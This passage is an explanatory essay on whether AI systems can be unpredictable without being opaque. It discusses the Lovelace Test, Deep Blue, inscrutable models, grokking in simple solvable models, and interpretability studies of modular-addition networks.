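In the Turing Test, a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, complained that this encourages programmers to build systems that trick people. They proposed a test of whether a machine can originate something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, an artificial agent *A*, designed by a human *H*, passes if and only if:

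1. *A* produces an output *O*.
2. *O* results from processes that *A* can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
3. *H*, or someone with *H*'s knowledge and resources, cannot explain how *A* produced *O* by appeal to *A*'s architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

The third condition makes opacity to the designer part of the definition of creativity, so surprise alone is not enough. Bringsjord and colleagues dismissed Turing's reply to Lovelace because they thought computers surprise us only superficially, when we have not been clever or careful enough. *Thinking Machines?* (2020), from Mind Matters, an outlet that opposes the idea of machine minds, also denies that surprising results amount to creativity. In *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, Marks accepts that programs often give results nobody anticipated, and asks whether the programmer can explain them afterwards.

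The test therefore concerns explanation after the fact, not advance prediction. The Game of Life fails it when it runs the R pentomino, because someone with a record of the run can explain why each cell is alive or dead. Even if the test defined creativity well, it would not show that surprising behaviour requires opacity.

It is also unclear what counts as an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody can explain in complete detail how a long program produced its output, such as why it printed 3.16 and not 3.17. By that standard many dull programs would pass, much as any long simulation is opaque on Humphreys's definition. If a rough explanation is enough, such as that the computer took an input, processed it and produced an answer, no machine passes. People would fail too, because the same explanation applies to them.

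Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that no machine can pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build an agent could explain its output given enough time. The criticism extends to agents that learn, since the designer could work out what data would lead to that output. This is too optimistic about modern neural networks, whose designers often cannot give such explanations. But the criticism also shows that the test's result depends on how much the designer knows, which is another problem with the test.

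Suppose two engineers independently build identical programs that write stories. One has studied her program closely and can explain its stories, but the other cannot explain his. The same story then counts as creative when his program writes it but not when hers does. If he reads her notes, his program stops counting as creative, although nothing in it has changed. Defenders of the test could avoid this by replacing the actual designer with an ideal one who knows everything about the program. But an ideal designer could explain any deterministic program by tracing its steps, so no deterministic program would pass.

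The test also wrongly accepts some mistakes. An image classifier that always labels a certain photograph of a bus as an ostrich, for reasons its designers cannot find, meets all three conditions. People do not apply this standard to each other, either. If neuroscientists explained in detail how a composer's brain produced a symphony, the symphony would be no less original.

Turing noticed that describing how a machine could do something seldom impresses people who doubt that it can. They consider the method "really rather base" because it is mechanical. The Lovelace Test makes this reaction a rule, since a machine fails if its designers can explain how it produced its output.

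Riedl proposed a different test that has no condition about the designer. A human evaluator chooses a type of artwork and sets some constraints. For example, the evaluator might ask for a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy and the girl has to save the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee checks that the task is realistic for an average person, and the machine passes if the evaluator is satisfied. No story generator could pass when Riedl wrote, but current language models routinely write stories like this. The evaluator may know exactly how the machine works, so a transparent machine could pass.

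### Predicting a better player

There is also an argument that people cannot fully predict a machine that is better than they are at some task, however well they understand it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued that people cannot foresee what minds much greater than their own will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who write about the risks of AI, applied this to individual decisions. For chess, the argument goes as follows:

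1. A program plays better chess than a certain person.
2. Suppose the person could predict every move the program would make in any position.
3. The person could then play those moves, and so play as well as the program.
4. This contradicts the first step, so the person cannot predict every move.

The argument does not depend on opacity. If it is sound, it applies even to someone who has read and understood every line of the program.

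IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, is the standard example. It searched through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers and so on, and scored the positions it reached. Suppose move A lets the opponent choose between positions worth +3 and −5 to Deep Blue, and move B between positions worth +1 and 0. A good opponent picks whichever is worse for Deep Blue, so A is worth −5 and B is worth 0, and Deep Blue plays B. The scores combined thousands of features, such as king safety, which engineers had built in with advice from grandmasters. The engineers had also used computers to help set some of the weights. An informed person could explain the parts and rules, so Deep Blue was transparent to its designers.

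The chess computer Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in the three minutes allowed for a move. A person checking one position per second would need more than 1,100 years to examine that many. Deep Blue's designers could not play at Kasparov's level, and could not work out its moves without running it. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky point out that if the designers had chosen a move for every position themselves, Deep Blue could not have played better than they did. They had to give up knowing its moves in advance to build a program that played better than they could.

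They could still predict the likely result of a game. In the Elo system for rating chess players, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 800 points gives an expected score of 0.99. An observer could therefore be almost certain that Deep Blue would beat an ordinary club player, without knowing how. The result against Kasparov was much less certain, since he had won their 1996 match by 4 to 2. Yudkowsky compares this kind of forecast to riding with a driver who knows the city. The passenger cannot predict each turn, but can predict that they will reach the airport. Such forecasts depend on knowing what a system is aiming at and how good it is, and one can often learn both without reading any code.

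The argument fails if the observer has a copy of the program. Someone with a second Deep Blue could run it on the current position and, if it were fast enough, see the move before the original played it. This person could play as well as Deep Blue, but only by consulting the copy, so there is no contradiction. The copy might occasionally choose a different move, because a timed search split across many processors can stop at slightly different points.

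The conclusion is also weaker than it may seem, because it only rules out predicting *every* move. A weaker player might guess most of a program's moves and still lose because of the ones they miss. If each guess has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance of guessing 40 moves in a row correctly is about 1.5%.

The third step is not true of every skill either. It holds in chess, where anyone who knows the best move can play it. But a spectator can predict that an Olympic sprinter will run 100 metres in under eleven seconds without being able to do the same. This exception leaves much of Yampolskiy's general claim unaffected, because he is writing about decisions, and people could copy many of an AI system's decisions if they knew them in advance.

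With these limits, the argument is good evidence that opacity is not necessary for unpredictability. It has an advantage over the example of Rule 30, for which somebody may still find a shortcut. If a program plays better than a person, that alone shows that the person cannot work out all its moves unaided during a game. Deep Blue was also built for a purpose, whereas Rule 30 is a curiosity picked out from many small programs.

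### Inscrutable and nonintuitive models

In a 2018 article, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Solon Barocas distinguished two complaints about machine learning. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that people cannot in practice inspect and understand them. It is nonintuitive if people can see its rules but cannot sensibly explain why those rules work.

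Evolv, a company that analysed recruitment data, found that people who applied for jobs using a browser they had to install, such as Firefox or Chrome, performed better and changed jobs less often. A model that adds two points to such an applicant's score is easy to follow, although it may be hard to say why the browser should matter. The pneumonia model that Lipton described was nonintuitive in the same way until people learned how hospitals treated patients with asthma.

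People can follow a model completely and still find it surprising if its rules are nonintuitive. Making a model readable therefore does not ensure that its rules will make sense. To find out why an applicant's browser predicts job performance, for example, one has to study job applicants, because the model's code does not explain the link. But the surprise comes when people read the rule, and afterwards they can easily predict what the model will do with any applicant. Deep Blue's designers, by contrast, had good reasons for its rules and still could not predict its moves.

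### Understandable programs with incomprehensible output

In *Towards Transparent Machine Learning*, Juliano (2019) imagined machine learning in which the trained model is an ordinary program. The learning system would search only for programs that a reasonably skilled engineer could read and modify. Juliano had not built such a system, and expected early versions to produce unreadable code with meaningless names.

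Juliano discusses Yampolskiy's claims that some decisions made by intelligent systems have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to humans, and that some have a completely accurate explanation that no human can fully understand. In Juliano's scheme the program is its own explanation, so the explanation is accurate by definition. He argues that people can also understand it, because the search excludes illegible programs, though this may also exclude the most effective ones. If a program grew to hundreds of billions of lines, people could divide it up and add readers until they collectively understood it.

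This last suggestion is hard to accept. Reading 100 billion lines in a year would take 400,000 engineers, each reading 1,000 lines a day for 250 days. Each might understand their own part, but that would not be enough for anyone to understand how the parts work together.

Juliano also argues that understanding a program is different from understanding its output. If the search included programs for superintelligence, or intelligence far beyond that of humans, he says that either the legibility requirement would keep the search from finding them, or the search would find programs that people could understand but whose output they could not, even working together. He thinks the second is more likely. The output might be too abstract, or new results might arrive faster than people could study them.

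This is a conjecture, and Juliano gives no example of such a program. It also goes well beyond unpredictability. As he notes, nobody can predict the wording of the next scientific paper, but scientists can understand and use it. Deep Blue's moves were also mostly unpredictable but understandable, since experts could analyse them after the game. Small transparent programs show that people can understand rules without foreseeing the results, but not that the results would be beyond human understanding.

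### Mistaking ignorance for a mind

People sometimes treat their inability to explain a machine's behaviour as evidence about what the machine is. Nate Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise* gives an example. In the first game of its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, Deep Blue moved a rook for no apparent reason, and Kasparov concluded that it must have looked very far ahead. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later told Silver that a bug had made it choose the move at random.

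In *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (2024), the legal scholar Daria Kim criticises people for treating emergent behaviour as a sign that AI is acquiring "a mind of its own". In her view, the emergent property of a neural network is its ability to predict numbers, which no single neuron has, much as a building gives shelter and a single brick does not. Calling a network a black box means that people have limited insight into how its numbers relate to meanings, not that a hidden agent is at work. She attributes the difficulty of predicting networks to complexity, nonlinearity, new data and the use of randomness. She urges lawyers to look for the human decisions behind what AI systems do.

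Kim is right that neither emergence nor opacity is evidence of a mind. She also says that attributing human-like agency to neural networks is as bizarre as attributing it to growing crystals, but her argument does not establish this. She relies on the fact that a network's parts and their interactions fully determine what it does. Many philosophers think the same is true of the human brain, without concluding that people have no minds. Explaining every step by which a machine reached its answers would not settle whether it was thinking.

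## Learning experiments with models simple enough to inspect

Rule 30 and Antihydra do not learn, and training could add other surprises. Large neural networks are poorly suited to testing whether those surprises depend on opacity, because nobody can fully explain such networks. Researchers have therefore trained much smaller models, some with only a handful of parameters, and found that these can also improve late and suddenly. For several of these models, the researchers could calculate in advance when the improvement would happen.

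### Grokking in a small neural network

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small neural network on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 50 + 60 is 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. Likewise, 5 ÷ 3 is 34, because 34 × 3 is 102, which is 5 more than 97. The researchers trained the network on a random half of the 9,312 possible divisions and tested it on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to fill the gaps in a table of unfamiliar symbols.

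In fewer than 1,000 training steps the network got nearly all its training examples right, but it still did no better than chance on divisions it had not seen. Little changed until about step 100,000, when accuracy on the unseen divisions began to climb. It came close to 100% near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues used the term "grokking" for this sudden success on unseen examples long after a model has fitted its training examples.

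The length of the wait depended on the amount of data. In a related task, when the network had barely enough examples, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the typical wait by 40% to 50%. With the formula *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the network only memorised its training examples, even when trained on 95% of the table.

The network had about 400,000 parameters. At first nobody knew what was happening inside it during the wait, so opacity was an obvious possible explanation, though researchers have since reverse-engineered a similar network. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced grokking in networks that learned from images, text and molecules, and eliminated it in networks that learned arithmetic. Grokking was therefore not limited to arithmetic, but all these models were neural networks.

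### Grokking with four weights

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found a similar delay in a linear regression with four weights. The task was to tell whether a number *x* is positive. The model calculated

*w*₁*x* + *w*₂*x*² + *w*₃*x*³ + *w*₄ sin(100*x*)

and answered yes if the result was above zero. The first term is enough to solve the task, and the others are distractions. Miller and colleagues gave the model only two training examples. They started *w*₁ at 0.0005 and the other weights at 0.9, and penalised large weights as well as errors.

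Many settings of four weights fit two examples, including settings that rely on the distractions. The model soon found one of these. Between about 20 and 1,000 passes through the data, it did much worse on new numbers than on its training examples. Grokking occurred only with the penalty, which slowly moved the weights towards a simpler solution. By about 2,000 passes the gap had nearly closed, although accuracy on new numbers did not reach 100% in every run.

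Miller and colleagues produced delayed success in a model with four weights. Such a model is hardly opaque, so delayed success does not require opacity. But they had to choose unusual starting weights to get this result, and anyone who knew about that choice could have expected a delay.

They also found grokking in Gaussian processes, this time with ordinary starting values. A Gaussian process predicts a new case from similar training cases. For each input, a number called the lengthscale determines how far apart two values can be and still count as similar. One task had 40 inputs, but the answer depended only on whether an even or odd number of the first three were "on". The other 37 were random noise. During training, the lengthscales of the three useful inputs shrank and those of the others grew, so the noise stopped affecting the model's predictions. Because each lengthscale has a plain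 meaning, a reader can follow how the model comes to rely on the useful inputs.

A simpler Gaussian process, which learned a sine wave, had only two adjustable numbers in its similarity measure, so Miller and colleagues could map the model's error and complexity for every combination of the two. They tried three starting points, and only the one with low error and high complexity led to grokking. They suggest that a model groks when a complicated solution is easier to reach than a simple one, and a penalty on complexity then slowly moves the model to the simple one. Someone with the map can tell before a run begins whether grokking is likely.

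### A jump that comes from the scoring

Grokking can also happen without a penalty. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) studied a "teacher" that multiplies 1,000 inputs by fixed random weights and adds up the results. A "student" of the same form adjusts its own weights to match the teacher's answers on a set of examples. The correct solution, the teacher's weights, is known from the start.

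The student's loss on new examples lags behind its training loss because a limited set of training examples covers some combinations of inputs poorly. Suppose the student's weight on one combination is wrong by 1, and the average square of that combination is 0.01 in the training examples but 1 in general. This error adds 0.01 to the training loss and 1 to the loss on new examples. Gradient descent also corrects the error a hundred times more slowly than if the average square in training were 1.

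Levi and colleagues used known results about random data to calculate the delay between 95% accuracy on the training examples and 95% on new ones. If *r* is the number of inputs divided by the number of examples, *r* is below 1, and the standard for a correct answer is very strict, the delay is approximately

ln(1/(1 − √*r*)) / (2*η*(1 − √*r*)²)

With a learning rate *η* of 0.01, the formula gives about 41 steps for 10,000 examples (*r* = 0.1) and about 56,000 steps for 1,111 examples (*r* = 0.9). When Levi and colleagues ran the training, the losses closely followed the curves they had calculated without fitting any constants.

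They also explained why accuracy seems to jump. An answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold, so accuracy depends only on how the loss compares with that threshold:

| Loss, as a multiple of the threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 1/4 | 95% |
| 1/10 | 99.8% |

The loss declines smoothly throughout, and nothing changes in the student when it crosses the threshold. Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump is an artefact of how they define accuracy rather than a change from memorising to understanding. Critics make a similar objection to reports of sudden abilities in language models. In the linear model, that objection applies only to the suddenness of the jump. The delay is real, because the loss on new examples falls later than the training loss.

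### A jump that the loss also shows

Scoring does not explain every jump. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found grokking in recursive feature machines, which are not neural networks and do not use gradient descent. The machines learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Each problem had 122 inputs, 61 for each of the two numbers, with a 1 marking the number's value and 0s elsewhere. The machine repeats these steps:

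1. It fits the training examples exactly, by solving equations that base each prediction on similarity to those examples.
2. It calculates how strongly its predictions respond to each input and each pair of inputs, and stores the averages in a 122-by-122 table.
3. It uses the table to change how much each input counts towards similarity, and starts again.

The training loss was zero in every round. For about the first eight rounds, accuracy on new problems stayed near zero and the loss on them hardly moved. Both then improved sharply, and accuracy reached 100%. An accuracy threshold cannot explain the sudden improvement, because the loss has no threshold. Mallinar and colleagues also checked whether averaging over the 61 possible answers had hidden steady progress on the correct one, and found that it had not.

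The table, however, changed steadily. Parts of it developed diagonal stripes, with each row a copy of the row above shifted by one place. The table's distance from a perfect striped pattern fell almost linearly over the first ten rounds, including those in which the loss showed no sign of the coming change.

For multiplication and division, the table looked disordered until the researchers rearranged its rows and columns by powers of 2. Multiplying powers of 2 means adding their exponents. For example, 8 × 32 is 2³ × 2⁵, which is 2⁸, or 12 modulo 61. The rearrangement turns multiplication into addition, and the stripes appear. Someone with full access to the table who didn't know this number theory could easily have taken it for noise.

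Mallinar and colleagues tested their explanation by transforming the inputs with random striped tables. An ordinary similarity-based learner given the transformed inputs did better than the machine that had to learn the stripes. The transformation also helped neural networks trained on 17.5% of the problems. They reached 100% accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, whereas networks given the original inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

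Opacity matters here in a way it does not for Antihydra, because the scores alone give no warning of the jump, but observers who look inside the model and know about the stripes can see it coming. The researchers learned what to look for from finished models, so their first account explained the jump only after the fact. Their more general measure of progress cannot give advance warning because it compares each table with the final one, but watching for the stripes in a new run could.

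### Steps that can be calculated in advance

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out why some networks learn in steps in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, nearly a decade before Power and colleagues described grokking. They studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but whose neurons only multiply their inputs by weights and add the results. A single layer could compute anything such a network can, but the deep network learns differently.

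The relation between a network's inputs and the correct outputs can be split into separate patterns, each with a strength *s*. In data about living things, for example, the difference between plants and animals would be a stronger pattern than the difference between roses and daisies, because it accounts for more of their properties. In the simplest case, the network has one pair of weights for each pattern: *u* leads from the input to the hidden layer, and *v* from there to the output. Their product, *a* = *uv*, is the strength that the network has learned so far. If the learning rate is small, gradient descent changes the weights according to

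*τ* d*u*/d*t* = *v*(*s* − *uv*)

*τ* d*v*/d*t* = *u*(*s* − *uv*)

where *τ* is one divided by the learning rate. This is the earlier toy network with two weights, except that the target is *s* instead of 1. The product therefore changes according to

*τ* d*a*/d*t* = (*u*² + *v*²)(*s* − *a*)

If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, so *u*² and *v*² are both *a*, and

*τ* d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

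Learning is slow at first because each weight's correction is multiplied by the other weight, which is tiny. It speeds up as the weights grow, and slows again as *a* approaches *s*. From a starting value *a*₀, the network learns half the pattern's strength in a time of

*t* = (*τ*/2*s*) · ln((*s* − *a*₀)/*a*₀)

Suppose *a*₀ is 0.001. For a pattern of strength 4, this time is ln(3,999)/8, or about 1.04*τ*. For a pattern of strength 1, it is ln(999)/2, or about 3.45*τ*. The same equation gives the whole course of learning:

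| Time | Strong pattern (*s* = 4) | Weak pattern (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5*τ* | 1% learned | 0.3% learned |
| 1*τ* | 43% | 0.7% |
| 1.5*τ* | 98% | 2% |
| 2*τ* | almost 100% | 5% |
| 3*τ* | almost 100% | 29% |
| 4*τ* | almost 100% | 75% |
| 5*τ* | almost 100% | 96% |

The network has almost finished learning the strong pattern before it makes much progress on the weak one, so the total error falls, levels off and falls again. Smaller starting weights make these steps stand out more. If *a*₀ is one millionth, the weak pattern takes 6.91*τ* to reach half strength, but its rise from 10% to 90% still takes only about 2.2*τ*.

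These steps occur in the training loss. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) calls this abrupt learning, to distinguish it from grokking. The steps are emergent in the loose sense that an ability suddenly appears, although no single update to the weights is sudden. But one can calculate them without simulating the training, so sudden learning can be predictable, and these steps are not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

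The solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the starting weights keep the patterns from competing. Saxe and colleagues also simulated networks with small random starting weights, and the solution was still a reasonable approximation. It also approximated a network with nonlinear neurons on the same task, but they warned that this result would probably depend on the problem.

The same equation helps explain how individual skills can appear suddenly while overall performance improves smoothly. *Position* (2025), which recommends studying simple layered models first, describes a model by Nam and colleagues that learns many separate skills. Each skill follows an S-shaped curve, and the model learns the most frequent skills first. It closely matched how a two-layer neural network acquired skills as training time, data or the number of parameters increased.

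*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reduces the idea to a sum, in which the total loss is roughly the combined frequency of the skills the model has not yet learned. Suppose the *k*th most common skill has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*². The loss is then about 6% of its starting value after ten skills and 0.6% after a hundred. Learning the 101st skill lowers the loss by less than 0.01% of its starting value, too little to notice, but a test of that skill would go from failure to success. Predicting when this will happen requires knowing the skill's frequency, which cannot be worked out from the total loss.

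### Predicting how long grokking takes

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) gave what they believe is the first complete proof of grokking. They proved that a ridge regression model fits its training examples early, keeps failing on new ones for a long time, and eventually succeeds on them. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. During training, this penalty acts as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

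An example with two weights shows the cause. Suppose the correct answer is always 0, both weights start at 1, and the only training example has inputs 1 and 0. The second input is 0, so the example gives no information about the second weight. With a learning rate *η* of 0.1 and a weight decay *λ* of 0.001, the updates are

*w*₁ ← (1 − *η* − *ηλ*)*w*₁ = 0.8999 *w*₁

*w*₂ ← (1 − *ηλ*)*w*₂ = 0.9999 *w*₂

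The first weight falls below 0.1 after 22 steps, and the model then fits its training example well. The second weight takes about 23,000 steps to do the same, and until then the model gives poor answers to new examples that use the second input. Halving the weight decay doubles the time the second weight takes.

The proof also covers this effect in larger models with more weights than examples. With 1,000 weights, 100 examples, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the formulas imply that the training loss falls below 0.01 within roughly 1,500 steps, while the loss on new examples stays above 0.01 for at least about 12,000 steps. Xu and colleagues' simulations followed the predicted trends. A two-layer neural network responded similarly to the same settings, but Xu and colleagues could not prove that it must respond this way.

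In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) can also predict whether a model will reach a given accuracy at all. Their model classifies examples using one faint but perfectly reliable input and hundreds of inputs that are pure noise. It soon fits most of its training examples by using chance patterns in the noise. As in Saxe and colleagues' network, the weight on the reliable input is a product of two parameters, so it grows slowly at first and follows nearly the same equation.

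If *ε* is the strength of the reliable input, its contribution eventually settles at

1 − *λ*/(*εq*)

or at 0 if this is negative. Here *q* is the share of the correct answers that the noise cannot fit. In one experiment there were 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, so *q* was about 0.1, and *ε* was 0.01. To reach 95% accuracy on new examples, the contribution had to be at least 0.83. A weight decay of 0.001 makes it 0, so Gning and Dohmatob predicted that the model would never get there, and it did not. A weight decay of 0.0001 makes it 0.9, which is enough. In the runs that did reach 95%, they did so at about the predicted time.

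In Xu and colleagues' model, weight decay eventually enables success on new examples. In Gning and Dohmatob's, grokking can happen without weight decay, and too much of it prevents success. An observer who knows how the model works can tell whether more weight decay would bring success sooner or prevent it, but one who sees only a learning curve may not, because the two models' curves can look alike.

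For small neural networks, researchers rely more on measurement. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) calibrates a formula on ten runs and tests it on 46 others that vary in learning rate, weight decay, task and network type. One version of the formula needs a quantity that researchers can observe only after grokking, so it cannot forecast grokking. The other uses the value of that quantity from earlier runs instead.

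Some forecasts do not require looking at the weights. According to *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), Notsawo and colleagues proposed in 2023 that grokking could be predicted from the training loss early in a run. This method could not work for Mallinar and colleagues' machines, because their training loss is always zero.

### Wolfram's trained rule arrays

The solvable models are predictable partly because their designers chose them to be solvable. In his 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram trained systems made of simple parts like those of Rule 30, without requiring the result to be solvable. His rule arrays are grids in which each cell applies one of two rules to cells in the row above. In one version, the rules are And, which gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and Xor, which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1. Training switches the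 rule in one randomly chosen cell and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

This crude method worked on several tasks. To find an array whose pattern died out after exactly 30 steps, it tried 1,705 changes and kept 780. In another task, the position of a black cell in the top row represented a number *x*, and the position of a black cell in the bottom row had to represent *f*(*x*) for a chosen function *f*. After 50,000 attempted changes, the array came close to computing *f*.

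Every rule in these arrays is visible and trivial, but Wolfram could find no readable account of how most of the solutions work. He describes them as solutions that just "happen to work". He compares them with arrays that people build by hand. The formula for Rule 30, for instance, can be written as

*x* ⊕ *y* ⊕ *z* ⊕ (*y* and *z*)

where *x*, *y* and *z* are the three cells above and ⊕ is Xor. An engineer can turn this into an array in which each part has an obvious purpose, but it is considerably larger than the ones that training found. Wolfram concludes that machine learning picks out pieces of computationally irreducible behaviour that happen to suit the task, so people can't expect a general explanation of how trained systems work. He also thinks that requiring understandable solutions would probably prevent the successes of modern machine learning.

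The observation is valuable, but the conclusion goes too far. Wolfram judged most of the solutions by looking at pictures, but Mallinar and colleagues' multiplication tables also looked disordered until someone rearranged them. He expects the arrays to be irreducible but does not prove it. It is also unclear what irreducibility would mean for a single finite array, since Zwirn and Delahaye's definition applies to an unlimited sequence of results.

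The training method also affects how readable a solution is. Random changes that do no harm can accumulate, and nothing in the procedure favours simple solutions. Wolfram also tried starting from a uniform array and always making the most helpful single change. For the task of making a pattern last a set time, this produced what he calls a very "mechanical" solution, but the method got stuck when he tried to train an array to compute the function *f*. The Gaussian process that learned to ignore 37 noisy inputs is another trained model with a readable solution.

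An array can be easy to predict even when no one has explained how it works. A function of three yes-or-no inputs has only eight cases, so anyone can run the array on all of them and record the answers. By contrast, people understand how Antihydra works but cannot determine whether it halts. Larger arrays are harder to predict on inputs outside their training. When Wolfram gave the array for *f* starting rows with several black cells, small changes to a row could alter the outcome, and he found no simple description of which changes did.

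It is debatable whether the arrays are transparent. People can explain each rule but not why training put it where it did, much as they can explain a neuron's arithmetic but not why its weights have the values they do. The arrays are therefore weak evidence that transparent systems can be unpredictable. If Wolfram is right that no better explanation exists, they are stronger evidence against Søgaard's conjecture that small models are never opaque.

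### How far these models are from deployed systems

Miller and colleagues' regression has four weights and Levi and colleagues' student has 1,000, while large language models have billions. The tasks also differ. Researchers who build a solvable model know everything it has to learn, so they can define success exactly, but nobody has a complete list of the skills a language model might learn from text.

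The training is also unusual. If Power and colleagues used their usual 512 examples per step, their network was trained on each division problem about 100,000 times in a million steps. Developers typically train language models on most of their text only once or a few times. Xu and colleagues cite reports of grokking in large language models, but also an argument by Jeffares and van der Schaar that grokking may appear only in very specific situations. Miller and colleagues likewise say it does not happen under normal circumstances.

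Mathematical theory does not yet fully explain how even fairly small networks learn. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that researchers have proved that learning happens in steps in linear networks, and in two-layer nonlinear networks with particular training data. Proving this for the whole course of training, especially in deeper networks, is still an open problem. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) studies small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and finds that their output tends to be repetitive during the plateau before they suddenly improve. It adds that there is no unified account of what happens during this plateau.

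*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that abilities in language models appear abruptly and at random, so they can emerge at different times in two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights. The starting weights also affect the timing in Saxe and colleagues' network, but there the difference can be calculated by putting *a*₀ into the formula, and nobody has such a formula for a large language model.

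## Experiments that open up trained neural networks

Levi and colleagues could calculate when their linear student would grok because they had chosen a model they could solve. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability start with a network that nobody can explain, work out what it has learned, and see whether it still surprises them. If networks are surprising because they are opaque, explaining one should make it easier to predict.

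### A network that adds on circles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and represented each number as an arbitrary symbol. The model soon fitted the training pairs, but succeeded on the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs.

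The researchers then worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. It places the numbers on circles, much like the hours on a clock, and adds by turning. Each circle has 113 positions. On the first, going up by one number means moving 14 positions. On the other four, it means moving 35, 41, 42 or 52. The network adds 100 and 50, which make 37 modulo 113, like this:

1. On the first circle, 100 is 1,400 positions from the start, which is position 44 after whole turns are left out. In the same way, 50 is at position 22.
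2. The network combines the two turns and arrives at position 66. It does this with a rule from school trigonometry, cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and position 66. The number 37 is also at 66, so it scores 1, the maximum.
4. It adds up the scores from all five circles and gives the answer with the highest total.

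One circle would not be enough. On the first circle the number 45 is at position 65, right next to 37, and scores 0.998. The other circles separate them:

| Positions per number | 100 | 50 | Their sum, and 37 | 45 | Score of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44 | 22 | 66 | 65 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 110 | 55 | 52 | 106 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 32 | 16 | 48 | 37 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 19 | 66 | 85 | 82 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 80 | −0.418 |

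If all five circles counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 45 only about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues found good evidence that the network works this way. It did no better than chance when they removed the five circles from its output, and its loss fell by 70% when they removed everything else. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in its main layer with simple formulas without affecting its accuracy.

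This explanation does little to help predict the network's answers, since anyone who can add modulo 113 can already work them out. The surprise was the network's sudden improvement during training.

### Progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to look back at the training. They calculated the loss the network would have if it used only the five circles (the restricted loss), and the loss it would have on its training examples without them (the excluded loss). If the network has merely memorised its examples, taking away the circles should make little difference. The two measures divide the training into three phases:

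| Phase | Passes through the data | Inside the network | On new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | It fits the examples without using the circles | It fails |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall | It still fails |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removes what it memorised | It suddenly succeeds |

For about 8,000 passes through the training data, the network was developing the method it later succeeded with, but its test scores hardly changed. They rose sharply only when the memorised answers faded away.

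This explains the jump but would not have let the researchers predict it. Both measures require knowing which five circles the network will use, which they learned from the finished network. They also tracked how concentrated the weights were on a few circles, which does not require knowing which ones, but this concentration rose sharply only during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come.

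Understanding what a network has learned is therefore different from understanding how it learns. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) still described the training dynamics behind these algorithms as an open problem. This fits Stein and Raidl's view that full access to training is not enough to understand it.

### The same task, a different algorithm

An explanation of one network may not apply to another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers to add modulo 59. One used the Clock, their name for the method that Nanda and colleagues had found. The other, a simplified transformer, used a different method, the Pizza.

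The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 5 lies on the line from 3 to 9, and so does the point halfway between 8 and 10. Both pairs add up to 6 modulo 12. Each sum has its own line, so the network can compute the sum from the line the midpoint falls on. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the clock, although the sums are different.

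With 59 positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and the network compensates by using several circles. When the researchers left it only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. The Clock network had no such weakness. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the intact networks' answers, but it follows from the algorithm each one uses.

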